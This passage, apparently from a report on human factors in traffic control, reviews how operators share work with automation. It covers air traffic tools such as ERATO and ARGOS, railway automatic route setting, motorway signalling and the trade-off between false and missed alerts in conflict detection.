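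These studies support a narrower conclusion for rail than the strip studies do for air. They show that dispatchers and line controllers depend on overheard talk, but they don't show how those operators would work with software that re-plans a timetable.

### Task analysis in the Grenoble control room

Canudas de Wit and colleagues studied road operators at the Grenoble ring-road centre using hierarchical task analysis, which divides a goal into smaller goals and then into actions. This analysis produced the seven steps of incident handling. The operators wore eye-tracking headsets. An analyst reviewed each recording and noted when the operator's gaze moved to another display and what the operator was doing there, such as typing or choosing from a menu. The analyst compared this with notes from observation and conversations with experts, drafted the hierarchy, revised it after each recording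 and checked it with a colleague.

The hierarchy doesn't give the order of the work, so the analyst added "plans" that state the sequence and conditions. In one plan for receiving a notification, the operator takes the phone call, makes notes if necessary, checks the source, recalls similar incidents if possible and opens a log. In another, the operator goes straight from the camera image to the log. Because several plans can lead to the same goal, the analysis can represent operators who work differently.

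The researchers turned each step into requirements for new software. An operator should be able to challenge a suggested response or ask for the reason behind it. The study also found gaps that a tool might fill. Operators had no obvious source of weather forecasts, and they relied mostly on experience to judge how much worse a lane closure would be just before the rush hour. They talked to colleagues to recall similar incidents, so when something unusual happened, there might be nobody on shift who had seen a similar event before.

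Canudas de Wit and colleagues acknowledge that eye-tracking is limited because a person can look at one thing and think about another. Operators may have looked at the incident form for a long time because it was useful, or only because it took a long time to fill in. Task analysis is also limited, because it describes the job as it is before a new tool changes it. The researchers suggested giving operators a summary of how well drivers were obeying the signs, but noted that reading it could become an extra task.

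Interviews about past incidents can cover serious accidents, which the Grenoble observers could not watch. In the critical decision method, which Gary Klein and colleagues published in 1989, an experienced person recounts a difficult case they handled. The interviewer then goes back over the account and asks what the person noticed at each decision, what else they considered and what would have changed their mind. This can reveal the cues behind a decision that took seconds. However, knowing how an incident ended affects how people remember it. They may also leave out broken rules, and often cannot describe their own habits. Mackay found the Paris controllers unusually good at explaining their work, and thought this was because they were constantly teaching students. Operators who rarely train anyone may find their work harder to explain.

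### Which warnings UK controllers believe

The Lancaster researchers found that controllers' trust in one another mattered a great deal, but trust in technology did not emerge as a significant issue when the main tools were radar and paper. British controllers now also have software that predicts conflicts. For *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) observed two UK operations rooms and simulator training, and recorded discussions with 12 controllers and with instructors at a training college.

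One controller recalled a tool that flagged many potential conflicts for an aircraft about to climb. At least half were false, and the skill lay in weeding those out. Another put a tool's accuracy at about 90 per cent and knew which situations called for caution, having been caught out in them before. These are two people's impressions, which the researchers did not check against logs of the software's warnings. They are still useful to a designer because both controllers relied on the tool in some situations and not in others. Procter and Rouncefield call the boundaries between these situations "trust contours".

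Controllers learn partly from each other, by noticing the shortcuts their colleagues take and discussing the reasons for them. Each watch, a group that works the same shifts, develops its own way of using the equipment. A designer who studied a single watch could therefore mistake its habits for those of the whole centre.

Procter and Rouncefield conclude that an AI tool can be useful without being perfectly dependable, provided that controllers can recognise when to doubt it and know what to do when they doubt it. That seems right for a tool whose weaknesses stay the same. But if the supplier retrains the model every few months, controllers may keep distrusting it where it has improved and trusting it where it has got worse. Although the study is part of Project Bluebird, none of the controllers' remarks concern AI agents in daily use.

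### Workshops with mock-ups

Observation and interviews deal with existing work. *Reinventing the Familiar* (Mackay, Fayard and colleagues, 1998) describes workshops held with the Paris team over nine months to find out what controllers would make of something new. Controllers acted out ideas with cardboard models and real strips, while a researcher played the computer and projected its responses. The scenarios came from events the researchers had seen in the control room, such as an aircraft circling for hours with parachutists on board and no ordinary flight plan.

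One prototype highlighted an aircraft on the radar when the controller tapped its strip. A controller suggested highlighting the route as well. Several colleagues liked this, but others argued that students would stop memorising the routes. In the next version, one tap highlighted the aircraft and a second tap highlighted the route.

The workshops also clarified that controllers wrote some notes on strips to remind themselves, some for colleagues and some as a legal record. New software would also need notes for the computer, but the team refused to write anything solely for "the system", even if it produced useful information. This simplified the design because the software has to read only the few notes it uses. A private reminder needs no computer at all, and a note to a colleague only has to appear on the colleague's desk.

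Workshops can miss what happens under pressure. Controllers who like an idea in a workshop may reject it when they have 20 aircraft on the frequency. Those who volunteer may also be keener on new technology than their colleagues.

### ERATO, an assistant modelled on controllers' reasoning

ERATO (En-Route Air Traffic Organizer) was an early attempt to build an intelligent assistant from a study of how controllers work. *Improving Air Traffic Control* (Gaillard and Leroux, 1994) describes the approach of ERATO's French developers, who first worked out how controllers reason and where that reasoning fails in heavy traffic.

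According to their model, controllers assume that every aircraft will behave normally. They expect a flight to Paris Orly to begin its descent about 30 nautical miles before a certain point, and ignore conflicts that would arise only if it descended earlier. To stay safe, they watch for one or two signs that the assumption is wrong. In very heavy traffic, they may stop watching for these signs. They also have to keep switching between problems, so assessing a conflict, which normally takes well under a minute, can take seven or eight minutes.

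ERATO therefore reduced the number of aircraft a controller had to think about at once. For any flight, it selected the aircraft that were or might be in conflict with it, plus those that would get in the way of a normal solution, such as an aircraft already at the level where the controller would want to send one of the conflicting pair. The program needed about 3,000 rules to represent what controllers know. Even with more than 25 aircraft in the sector, it never selected more than 12. Gaillard and Leroux estimated that a controller can handle about 15 efficiently.

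The developers chose not to show controllers the results of automatic conflict detection. Controllers would still have to find and solve each conflict, and the developers expected this to preserve the controllers' skills.

The filter could hide an aircraft that mattered, because its rules described how controllers normally act, and a controller might make a mistake or find an original solution. ERATO was therefore meant to compare the aircraft's actual positions with those that normal behaviour would produce, and to warn the controller when the filtered picture no longer applied. In 1994 the developers had not yet validated the rules, and they recognised that in busy traffic too many warnings could overwhelm the controller.

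Other functions also came directly from the study. When researchers asked controllers when they would act on an aircraft, they often answered with a place ("There"), so ERATO let them drag an aircraft along its path with the mouse and see where the others would be by then. A "what if" function showed the effect of a climb or a direct route before the controller committed to it. A reminder window listed problems by urgency. Controllers differed in how they divided about a quarter of situations into problems, so they could edit the list. By default, ERATO proposed the smaller problems because joining two is easier than splitting one.

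ERATO's developers presented the design to more than 180 qualified controllers. Even so, in experiments described in *Advanced decision aids for Air Traffic Controllers*, controllers used the tool in unexpected ways and developed different working methods with it.

ERATO entered full service at the Brest control centre in December 2015, more than 20 years after the 1994 description, and later at Bordeaux. According to the French Ecology Ministry's *ERATO* (2022), it still filtered the traffic, but it could also calculate how close two aircraft would come and when, and use colour to show whether the controller needed to act. In the 1994 design, the controller had to estimate the distance and timing.

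Technical failures soon after the switch delayed the planned increase in capacity at Brest. By 2017, the centre reported fewer losses of separation than before, with 14 per cent more traffic than in 2015. The average number of aircraft handled per hour under traffic restrictions rose by 2 to 27 per cent in all ten sector groupings the ministry lists. These are a government's figures for its own system, and they omit the number of separation losses. The ministry also gives extra staffing and better flow management part of the credit for shorter delays. But Brest's controllers had also given up paper strips, so the results are some evidence that controllers can work safely without paper if the new system has enough other benefits.

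France planned to absorb ERATO into a larger system, 4-Flight. The French Senate's finance committee reported that 4-Flight was due in 2015 but by 2022 had reached only two of the five en-route centres. A labour dispute at Bordeaux held up the modernisation again in 2025, according to another Senate report.

### When and how to involve operators

Developers often consult operators late or not at all. Of the 25 recent control-room studies that Mancuso and colleagues examined, three took a user-centred approach to both design and assessment, eight to assessment only, and 14 to neither. The US controllers' union has said that it had no part in SMART, the FAA's tool for traffic flow managers.

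Operators who join at the start can influence which problem the tool solves, while changes are still easy to make. But they have nothing to try out, and may simply ask for a better version of what they have. A realistic simulation later shows how the tool behaves under load, but by then the developer may be able to change little more than colours and menus. ERATO's history suggests involving operators at both stages. Expert workshops, which Veyrié, Hurter and colleagues used for an assistant that adapts its help to demand, fall between the two. The choice of operators matters as much as the timing. A group should include both newcomers and veterans, and people from more than one shift, because they disagree about what helps.

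If developers leave operators out, the signs usually appear in the control room before they show up in performance figures. Some functions go unused, as Maastricht's self-sorting strips did. Operators keep duplicate notes, like the sticky notes Mackay saw on the radar at Amsterdam after the approach centre tried to reduce paper. They also develop private workarounds and teach them to new colleagues. These signs don't prove that the developer ignored operators, since people found unexpected uses for ERATO too. But each points to something specific the tool fails to provide, and a manager who bans the sticky notes loses that information without fixing the problem.

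After a system goes live, the French air navigation service uses controllers' feedback and incident reports to compare the working methods taught in training with those that controllers have since developed on real traffic.

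## Dividing the work between operator and machine

Once designers know how operators work, they have to decide which parts of the job software should do. They can split the job in three main ways. In a division by stage, the software does one step, such as detecting conflicts, for every vehicle, and the operator does the next. In a division by case, the software handles some vehicles from start to finish and the operator handles the rest. In a division by moment, the split changes during the shift, and the software takes on more when the operator is overloaded.

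Suppose a controller has 20 flights and two of them are converging. If the work is divided by stage, the software flags the pair and the controller turns one of them. If it is divided by case, the software may already be in charge of both flights, in which case it solves the conflict without the controller. If it is divided by moment, the controller solves the conflict while the software takes over routine jobs, such as preparing other flights for the next sector.

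Most control rooms today divide the work by stage, so one side often repeats what the other has just done. A controller may need as long to check a proposed turn as to think of one. *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, 2025) compares this to an instructor sitting beside a trainee. Dividing by case lets the controller and the software work in parallel, but only if their flights rarely affect one another. Dividing by moment can relieve a busy operator, but the operator then has to keep track of who is doing what.

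### EASA's levels

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems by how much a person still decides. Its scale has three levels, each with two parts.

| EASA level | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps a person gather and interpret information | A conflict detector |
| 1B | Helps a person choose an action | A tool that recommends a turn |
| 2A, cooperation | Carries out tasks that a person hands to it | Software that transmits a clearance the controller has approved |
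| 2B, collaboration | Decides and acts on part of the work under supervision, with tasks moving between the two | Software that controls some flights while the controller watches over them |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with a person ready to step in | A quiet sector where the software alerts the controller to anything it cannot handle |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no supervision | A sector without a controller |

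Dividing the work by stage gives level 1A or 1B, or 2A if the software also carries out what the controller has chosen. Dividing it by case puts two levels in the same sector. The controller's own flights stay at 1A or 1B, while the delegated flights are at 2B if the controller has to supervise them and at 3A if the controller only has to respond to alerts. The same program could therefore move up a level if the centre changed only the controller's duties.

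When work is divided by moment, the system's position on the EASA scale moves up and down during a shift. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) associates level 2B with the ability to reassign tasks in real time, so a mature system of this kind would belong there. These placements are approximate because EASA classifies particular systems, not ways of dividing work.

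### Maastricht's argument for handing over whole flights

The Maastricht centre has chosen to divide the work by case. In *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, the centre's head of development, Hendrickx, describes two paths to full automation, using self-driving cars as a comparison.

One path to automation gradually adds functions for all traffic. The software first detects conflicts, later proposes solutions and eventually carries them out. Before it is good enough to work alone, it reaches a stage where it makes most of the decisions and operators only monitor it, which people do badly. Hendrickx considers that stage inevitable on this path. The other path fully automates a few simple situations early and then gradually adds more. The centre skips the monitoring stage because the software can already manage those situations by itself.

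Waymo's driverless taxis developed in this second way. According to de Rooij, the company gave up on cars that need a driver ready to take over, and built cars that drive themselves within particular urban areas. The European research programme SESAR has moved in the same direction. In its 2025 master plan, it renamed "high automation" as "confined automation", meaning software that makes all the decisions within a predefined scope. It aims to reach this level by 2045.

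The comparison with taxis is limited because nobody in a driverless taxi has to supervise it, whereas de Rooij expects controllers to stay responsible for every flight in their sector, including the delegated ones. If controllers have to keep watching the delegated flights, they are still monitoring. The Maastricht argument works only if the software becomes dependable enough for the centre to stop expecting controllers to watch those flights. Hendrickx foresees liability shifting from operators to organisations and manufacturers, which would fit such a change.

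A second difficulty with expansion is that a controller left with three flights out of forty mostly watches, however the expansion came about. De Rooij suggests guaranteeing the controller a minimum number of flights, but points out that this would return some simple flights to the controller and reduce the centre's gain.

### The ARGOS prototype

Maastricht is developing its ARGOS system on this plan. Hendrickx lists the prototype's requirements. It must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart at any moment, and plan for 6 miles one minute ahead and 8 miles eight minutes ahead to allow for prediction errors. It should send each flight directly to its exit point, let it climb as early and descend as late as possible, keep it inside the sector, and avoid repeatedly changing its solutions. More advanced requirements include sorting flights into basic and non-basic. The software sends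 its instructions by data link, a text channel to the cockpit, and compares them with the settings the aircraft transmits back.

The plan has three modes short of full automation, which de Rooij sets out in detail:

- ARGOS suggests a plan for every flight, and the controller approves it, rejects it or asks for another. ARGOS then carries out the approved plans for flights with a data link.
- An algorithm assigns some flights to ARGOS, which plans and carries out everything for them. The controller handles the rest and can take back any flight.
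- ARGOS controls all flights and alerts the controller when one is outside its competence.

Only the middle mode of ARGOS divides the work purely by case, with some flights going to the machine and the rest to the controller. When ARGOS suggests plans for every flight, the controller has to check them all, which is the gradual approach that Hendrickx argued against. When it controls every flight, the controller only monitors. Maastricht can defend full automation for very light traffic, and EUROCONTROL gives night traffic as its example, but a person watching a screen is most likely to lose concentration on a quiet night.

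In January 2026 ARGOS was still a prototype, but controllers had already received related display aids. Since 2020, their clearance menus have used colour to mark occupied flight levels, and in 2024 they got LORD, the display of safe and unsafe headings. Both help a controller choose an action, so they belong to division by stage. Aircraft equipment is also a constraint. In 2024 only about 130 of Maastricht's 5,500 daily flights used the connection through which an aircraft shares its own predicted path. De Rooij reports that the centre expected 800 a day in 2026, and that the equipment becomes compulsory on new European aircraft in 2028.

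### What six controllers chose to delegate

*Flight Allocation in Shared Human-Automation en-Route Air Traffic Control* (De Rooij, Borst and colleagues, 2021) first reported an experiment on which flights controllers would delegate to software. Six Maastricht controllers each spent about 95 minutes in a simulator with the same 104 flights, 15 to 30 of them in the sector at any time. When a flight arrived, the controller either took it or delegated it, and could change that decision later.

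The software followed simple rules. It kept its own flights apart by changing their levels, and delivered them to their exit points. It could not turn an aircraft or give it a shortcut. If a delegated flight conflicted with one of the controller's, the controller had to resolve the conflict.

Each flight's colour suggested whether the controller or the software should handle it, and every controller received different suggestions. The colours suggested that one controller give the software flights that would change level by no more than 2,000 feet, and that another give it those that would change by more. For two others, the suggested split was geographical, with the software handling one half of the airspace. Of the last two, one received the suggestion to delegate every flight and the other to delegate none.

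Most controllers ignored the colour-coded suggestions. The controller advised to delegate nothing gave the software 80 per cent of the flight time. Only one controller seriously tried to follow the scheme, after noticing that the software was handling one half of the airspace. On average, the software controlled flights 78 per cent of the time, and every controller delegated more than half.

Controllers were selective about when they took control of a flight. De Rooij found that they issued 51 per cent of all clearances while controlling flights for only 23 per cent of the flight time. A controller would often take a flight, give it a shortcut that the software could not give, and hand it over within a minute. In de Rooij, Tisza and Borst (2024), *Flight-Based Control Allocation*, all six controllers agreed that a person should handle complicated climbs and descents, and three flatly rejected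 dividing the work by geography.

This explains why delegating so much did not clearly reduce the workload that controllers reported. The software handled most of the routine cruising, and the controllers kept the work that needed thought. Measuring automation by the share of flights can therefore mislead, because a centre could truthfully report that software controlled 78 per cent of its traffic while people still gave half the instructions.

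The experiment shows that controllers will share a sector with software, but it is weak evidence for how they should divide the work. No two controllers received the same suggestions, so it is hard to separate personal taste from the quality of the scheme. The experiment also had light traffic, no wind or radio, and software that never failed.

The Delft group then looked for a better basis for suggestions. Fifteen controllers rated the complexity of 36 flights added to real radar pictures. They largely agreed about which other aircraft made a flight complicated, mostly those that would come close to it at an overlapping altitude. One allocation method might therefore suit most controllers. *Developing a complexity-based flight allocator for a shared human-automation air traffic control* (Verkade, 2026) presents such a method, which counts the interactions each flight would probably have.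 The allocator consistently gave the harder flights to the controller. But the two controllers who tried it moved many flights back and forth by hand and had little trust in either the allocator or the automation. Two people are too few to settle the matter, but their response suggests that controllers can agree on which flights are complex and still not accept a program's division of them.

### Conflicts across the boundary

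Suppose a sector contains 40 flights and the controller has delegated 24 of them, keeping 16. Any two flights could in principle conflict, and the number of possible pairs is 40 × 39 ÷ 2 = 780. They fall into three groups:

| Pair | Calculation | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both delegated | 24 × 23 ÷ 2 | 276 | 35% |
| Both with the controller | 16 × 15 ÷ 2 | 120 | 15% |
| One of each | 24 × 16 | 384 | 49% |

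In the 276 delegated pairs, the software can move either aircraft or both, and it has access to its plans for them. The controller has the same freedom in another 120 pairs. In the remaining 384, the software controls one aircraft and the controller controls the other. Each may wait for the other to act, or both may act at once and turn the aircraft towards each other again.

Delegating 60 per cent of the flights also relieves the controller of only 35 per cent of the pairs, the 276 in which both aircraft are delegated. The other 504 still involve at least one of the controller's aircraft. The aircraft in most pairs will never come near each other, so these figures count the potential conflicts someone has to rule out, not actual conflicts. A good allocation cannot change the 384 pairs that combine a delegated aircraft with one of the controller's, but it can make sure that few of them turn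 into conflicts.

A controller can easily miss a conflict of this kind. In the six-controller experiment, a short-term alert surprised one controller because the delegated aircraft had emerged from "a sea of blue aircraft" (blue marked the software's flights). All six said they paid less attention to those flights, although they knew they were still responsible for them. In another Delft experiment, ten controllers looked for conflicts in still images of traffic. The time they took to find one depended mostly on how many of the aircraft were new to them, and less on the total. A delegated flight that the controller has never looked at counts as new, however long it has been in the sector.

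Conflicts between a flight handled by the controller and one handled by the software therefore need their own rule, and de Rooij discusses several. The controller can always solve the conflict, which keeps the controller's plan intact, but the controller must notice it in time. The software can always move its own flight, which saves the controller work but may cause a long detour when a small change to the other aircraft would be enough. The software can also propose a solution and wait for approval, but then the controller has to do the checking that dividing the work by case was meant to avoid. Or an algorithm can choose the aircraft that a change would disrupt least and tell whoever controls it to act. Researchers have developed that method for a concept in which each controller follows particular flights across a wide area.

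De Rooij's largest experiment tested whether a better allocation could prevent such conflicts. Fourteen controllers each did a 25-minute exercise twice, working with 88 flights from a real Saturday evening over Belgium and Luxembourg. This time they could not change the allocation, which gave the software roughly half the flights. In one run, the software took flights on simple paths and those to and from Amsterdam. In the other, a fast simulation predicted which pairs of flights would come within 10 nautical miles of each other, and the allocation assigned each pair either both to the controller or both to the software.

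Grouping the flights that would interact worked better than dividing them by route, though not on every measure. Controllers used their distance-checking tool about equally often in both runs, but with grouping they checked fewer mixed pairs and more pairs in which both flights were theirs. All eight short-term conflict alerts, each with a different controller, occurred in the run that divided flights by route. Nine of the 14 controllers preferred grouping, two preferred division by route and three had no preference. Flight distances hardly differed between the runs. Reported workload was clearly lower with grouping only in the last five minutes, when division by route happened to leave the controllers with far more flights.

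The alerts occurred because the software was programmed with the level agreed with the next sector for Amsterdam arrivals, but not with the rule that they had to reach it 10 miles before the boundary. It therefore descended them late, into the path of a westbound flight assigned to the controller. Adding the rule would probably have prevented most of these conflicts under either allocation. Controllers also disliked having to move their own aircraft when the software could have started a planned descent sooner. De Rooij recommends letting the software solve mixed conflicts that have an obvious solution, and letting the controller ask it to solve others.

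Handing over a single conflict rather than a whole flight raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Lundberg, Klang and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Assistant Concept for Enroute Air Traffic Management*, asked a handful of Swedish air traffic control experts to consider an assistant that would steer one aircraft past three others. The experts doubted its value because any of the other pilots might request a new route and upset the plan, and they couldn't tell how the assistant would react. They were happier to let it watch a flight for up to half an hour and report when a shortcut no longer crossed a restricted area. They would still check the shortcut for conflicts themselves, which takes about ten seconds. Watching for a restricted area can be handed over separately because the area, unlike other aircraft, doesn't move.

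### Shifting tasks when the controller is busy

Researchers call a system adaptive if the software changes the division of work, and adaptable if the operator does. Adaptable systems are easier to build and leave the operator in control, and de Rooij notes that the FAA recommends them over a fixed level of automation. But an operator who is already overloaded has to find time to delegate, and people tend to keep the interesting tasks even when the software would do them better.

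CODA, a European research project, is developing an adaptive assistant for en-route controllers. It is limited to supporting tasks, such as changing a transponder code (the number that identifies an aircraft on radar), choosing a standard arrival route or preparing a handover. Veyrié and colleagues describe three modes. In Manual, the assistant only monitors and informs. In Proactive-Light, it offers to take a task and waits for approval. In Proactive-Strong, it takes the task and notifies the controller, who has a short time to veto.

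Three measures determine the mode: the traffic, the number of tasks waiting, and the controller's mental state, which the project estimates from signals such as brain activity, heart rate and eye movements. The assistant rates each measure as low (1), medium (2) or high (3), now and for the near future, and takes a weighted average of the two ratings. If traffic is medium now and expected to be high soon, equal weights give a score of 2.5. The assistant uses the highest of the three scores. With a threshold of 2.3, for example, it would move from Manual to Proactive-Light once that score had stayed above the threshold for a set time. It would return to Manual only when the score fell below a lower threshold, perhaps 1.8, so that small fluctuations do not keep switching the mode.

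The Proactive-Strong mode also requires a reliable reading of the controller's mental state. Without one, the assistant switches to a more cautious mode. This keeps it from taking over tasks based on faulty sensor data, but a loose electrode could then return work to controllers when they are busiest.

Veyrié and colleagues rule out handing the assistant the tasks of finding and solving conflicts, handling emergencies, or giving any instruction that keeps aircraft apart. The purpose of an instruction matters more than its type. The assistant may propose a speed change to smooth the flow of traffic, but only the controller may make the same change to maintain separation. The assistant may not take any task for a flight in a suspected conflict. Handing over even a routine task can be a mistake, because the controller may be delaying an instruction on purpose or still negotiating with the next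 sector.

The project tested these ideas in three workshops between November 2023 and October 2024, with eight experienced controllers who were all instructors, three student controllers and two engineering students. The controllers' main demands concerned time. They found five seconds much too short to veto a transfer and suggested 10 or, preferably, 15. They wanted to be able to take a task back until the assistant had begun it. They also wanted about five minutes' notice of mode changes, because they plan that far ahead, and three minutes was already uncomfortable. They wanted a plain warning when they were fatigued, with details about their mental state only on request.

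These are opinions about a prototype, and the remarks on timing come from the last workshop, which only two controllers attended. They are useful for setting up a trial but don't show that shifting tasks reduces workload. An earlier experiment by Gianluca Di Flumeri and colleagues (2019), which used brain activity and eye movements to adjust the automation every five minutes, did improve controllers' performance and satisfaction. According to de Rooij, however, it had only two levels of automation, so the level was often too high or too low.

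CODA is also at a very early stage. SESAR 3 JU's *D2.2* (2024) gives the project's goal as moving from 1 to 2 on the technology readiness scale, on which 9 means proven in operation. The project assumes that employers will be allowed to assess controllers' mental states in real time, and that reliable AI assistants will be available to take over the tasks. Controllers and their unions could well contest the first assumption. CODA also covers only supporting tasks, which limits the relief it can offer, because conflicts are a large part of what makes a sector demanding.

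### Automatic route setting on the railway

Railways have divided control between operators and machines for decades. Automatic route setting follows each train's position, looks up its path in the timetable and requests the route from the interlocking shortly before the train needs it. If the route is safe, the interlocking sets the points and clears the signals. In the British version, which dates from the 1980s, the software also estimates the delays when two trains approach a junction together, and chooses which goes first. It selects actions and carries them out without an operator's approval. That would place it at EASA's level 2B or higher, although EASA has no authority over railways and the software follows fixed rules.

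Signallers can divide the work with route-setting software in three ways. They leave routine route setting to the software and do the planning themselves. They can exclude a particular train and route it by hand. They can also switch the software off for part of the area, typically when the timetable has broken down. The software then does less when the signaller has most to do, which is the reverse of what CODA intends. Signallers switch it off because it works from the timetable, and during serious disruption somebody has to enter every cancelled train and changed platform, so setting the routes by hand can be quicker.

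In *Development of design principles for automated systems in transport control* (2012), Nora Balfe and colleagues interviewed ten British users of the system. One of the main problems for users was poor feedback about what it was going to do. A signaller who can't tell which train the software will send first may set the route early to fix the order, or put an electronic reminder, meant for protecting blocked track, on a signal to hold the software back. In *Understanding Is Key* (2018), Balfe, Sharples and Wilson surveyed and observed signallers and found that understanding the automation mattered more for trust than how reliable or capable it was.

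Despite these problems, automatic route setting can help signallers. In a simulator experiment published in 2015, the same three researchers compared it with fully manual control and with a simpler system that sent trains along predefined paths. Signallers reported the lowest workload with automatic route setting, during both disruption and normal running, and their performance varied least. The simpler system gave much of the same benefit, probably at lower cost. However, an experiment lasting a few hours may not reproduce the worst days, when signallers turn automatic route setting off.

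Swedish researchers Kauppi, Wikström and colleagues proposed a different division of work in *Future train traffic control* (2006). They noted that dispatchers often switched off automatic functions they could not predict. In their design, the dispatcher edits a plan showing every train's intended path over the coming hours, and the software carries it out without ever changing the order of trains. The dispatcher always knows what the software will do but has to make every priority decision, which could become too much work in a dense network.

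Rail also needs a rule for handling trains the signaller controls alongside trains the software controls. If the signaller has taken one train out of the automation, the software may still give the junction to another train just before the first one arrives. The interlocking keeps the two apart whatever the signaller and the software do, so a poor rule only delays trains by minutes. Air traffic control has no equivalent protection, so the lessons from rail apply better to workload and trust than to safety.

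### Automatic signs and signals on the road

On roads, adaptive traffic lights usually run themselves, and operators step in for crashes, roadworks and large events. On English motorways, a system called MIDAS detects slowing traffic through sensors and lowers the speed limit on the signs to protect vehicles at the back of the queue. Operators are responsible for closing lanes after a crash.

The operator and the software can both request the same sign, so the division of work has to cover shared equipment. If an operator is using a sign to warn of a crash when the software requests it for a queue warning, the system needs a fixed order of priority. The operator also needs to see which message is on display, because drivers will respond to that message and the operator has to judge from the cameras whether it is having the intended effect.

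## Detecting problems and raising alarms

A detector continuously checks every aircraft or stretch of road and alerts the operator to the few that need attention. It can fail by missing a real problem or by raising an alert when nothing is wrong. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other, so designers have to decide how many false alerts to accept for each problem caught.

### How detection works in the air and on the ground

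Short-term conflict alert is the controller's last automatic warning before two aircraft lose separation. The software uses position, height and speed data from radar and similar sources to project each aircraft's path a short way ahead and check whether any two will come too close. It gives up to two minutes' warning, according to SESAR JU, and the controller has to assess the situation and act at once.

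A simple projection produces many false alerts because an aircraft climbing towards another's level looks dangerous even if its pilot is about to level off 1,000 feet below. Newer versions therefore also use data sent from the aircraft, such as the level it is heading for and how fast it is turning. The intended level can reveal a mistake before the aircraft starts to climb, for example if a pilot has followed an instruction meant for someone else. In SESAR JU's own trials, the extra data reduced unnecessary alerts without reducing the number of relevant ones.

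At 35 major US airports, a system called ASDE-X tracks traffic on the runways and taxiways. It combines surface radar with signals from transponders, the devices that identify an aircraft or vehicle and help locate it. If it predicts a collision, it warns the tower with a sound and a message on the screen.

Road detectors mostly pick up events that have already happened. Sensors in or beside the carriageway detect slowing traffic, radar detects stationary vehicles, and video software identifies stopped cars or people on foot. Some newer systems also use data from the cars themselves. Detecting a stopped car is generally easier than predicting whether two aircraft will be too close in two minutes, because the pilots or the controller may already be about to prevent the conflict.

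Railways rely less on alarms to prevent collisions. Besides the interlocking, many lines have equipment that brakes a train if it passes a red signal. Signallers still receive alarms about failed equipment and about trains that have passed a signal without permission.

### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a detector examines 100,000 pairs of aircraft, of which 100 are heading for a conflict. It catches 99 per cent of the conflicts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 99,900 pairs. The controller gets 99 true alerts and 999 false ones, so only about 9 per cent of the alerts are real.

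| Real conflicts caught | Harmless pairs flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 999 | 9% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 99 | 10 | 91% |

The share of alerts that are real rises much more when a detector flags fewer harmless situations than when it catches the last few conflicts it misses. If *p* is the proportion of situations that are real conflicts, *d* the proportion of those the detector catches and *f* the proportion of harmless situations it flags, the share of alerts that are real is *pd* ÷ (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When one situation in a thousand is a real conflict, *f* must also be as low as about one in a thousand for even half the alerts to be real.

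The phrase "false alarm rate" can therefore mislead a buyer. For the detector in the first row, it could mean either the share of harmless pairs flagged (1 per cent) or the share of alerts that are false (91 per cent).

It may be right to accept a high share of false alerts. A false conflict alert takes a few seconds of a controller's attention and may prompt an unnecessary turn, while a missed conflict can kill hundreds of people if nobody else notices it. If the harm from a miss is *M* and the harm from a false alert is *F*, the detector should raise an alert whenever the chance of a real conflict is above *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*). If a miss is 999 times as harmful as a false alert, this threshold is one in a thousand.

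Replacing the detector in the table's first row with the one in the fourth removes 899 false alerts but adds nine missed conflicts. This is worthwhile only if a missed conflict is less than about 100 times as bad as a false alert.

The harm done by a false alert or a missed problem depends on the situation. The tenth false alert in 15 minutes does more harm than the first because it takes attention from other aircraft. A missed problem matters less if another protection backs up the detector, such as the collision avoidance device in the cockpit. On a motorway, a false alert may only make an operator glance at a camera, but if the software closes a lane by itself, the same error delays thousands of drivers.

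Railway engineers long ago designed the circuits that detect trains so that a failed circuit normally shows the track as occupied, even if the track is empty. The railway accepts the resulting delays to avoid showing an occupied track as clear. False "occupied" indications still create a safety risk, because staff may have to authorise drivers to pass red signals under special procedures.

### Warning time, ranking, sound and suppression

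Two jets flying head-on at 450 knots each close at 15 nautical miles a minute. The software has to raise the alert when they are 35 miles apart to give two minutes' warning before they are within 5 miles of each other. An earlier warning would give the controller more options, but prediction errors grow with time. If the software has a jet's direction wrong by one degree, its predicted position is off by a quarter of a mile after two minutes and by 1.3 miles after ten. Aircraft near airports turn, climb and descend more often and fly closer together, so the software would need different settings there.

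A system that waits longer before raising an alarm can detect road incidents more accurately. A car that has been stationary for two seconds may be in a queue, but one that has not moved for a minute has probably broken down. Researchers for Caltrans, California's transport department, found that detecting more incidents with fewer false alarms generally means taking longer to detect them. They advised control centres to decide whether detection rate, false alarms or speed matters most to them before writing a specification.

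When several alerts arrive together, the software has to rank them. Sorting by time remaining is simple, but two aircraft that will pass 4.5 miles apart in 60 seconds may be less urgent than two on course to collide in 90 seconds. A road traffic centre would normally rank a car stopped in a traffic lane above one on the hard shoulder. Ranking also lets the software list uncertain detections without sounding an alarm, and keep the alarm for likely ones.

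An audible alarm alerts an operator who is looking elsewhere, but it also interrupts radio calls and can disturb colleagues. Different problems may also trigger the same sound. *The impact of alerting designs on air traffic controller's eye movement patterns* (Kearney, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes a system used in five European countries that has the same sound for three critical alerts. A controller who hears it may have to look at the screen to find out what is wrong. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) warns that if a conflict alert is often false and sounds like other alarms, controllers may start to disregard the others too.

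Designers also have to choose which alerts to suppress. Without a filter, a traffic jam would produce a stopped-vehicle alert for every car in it, and military aircraft flying in formation would set off a conflict alert continuously. But a filter that ignores stationary traffic can hide a car that has broken down in the queue. A filter is safer if it suppresses alerts for a stated reason, such as a known queue, and shows the operator that it is on.

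### Runway alerts that worked and failed

In January 2023, a Delta airliner was accelerating for take-off at New York's JFK airport when an American Airlines jet crossed the runway ahead of it without permission. ASDE-X warned the tower, and five seconds later the controller cancelled the take-off, according to the NTSB, the US accident investigator. The Delta jet had reached 121 mph but slowed in time.

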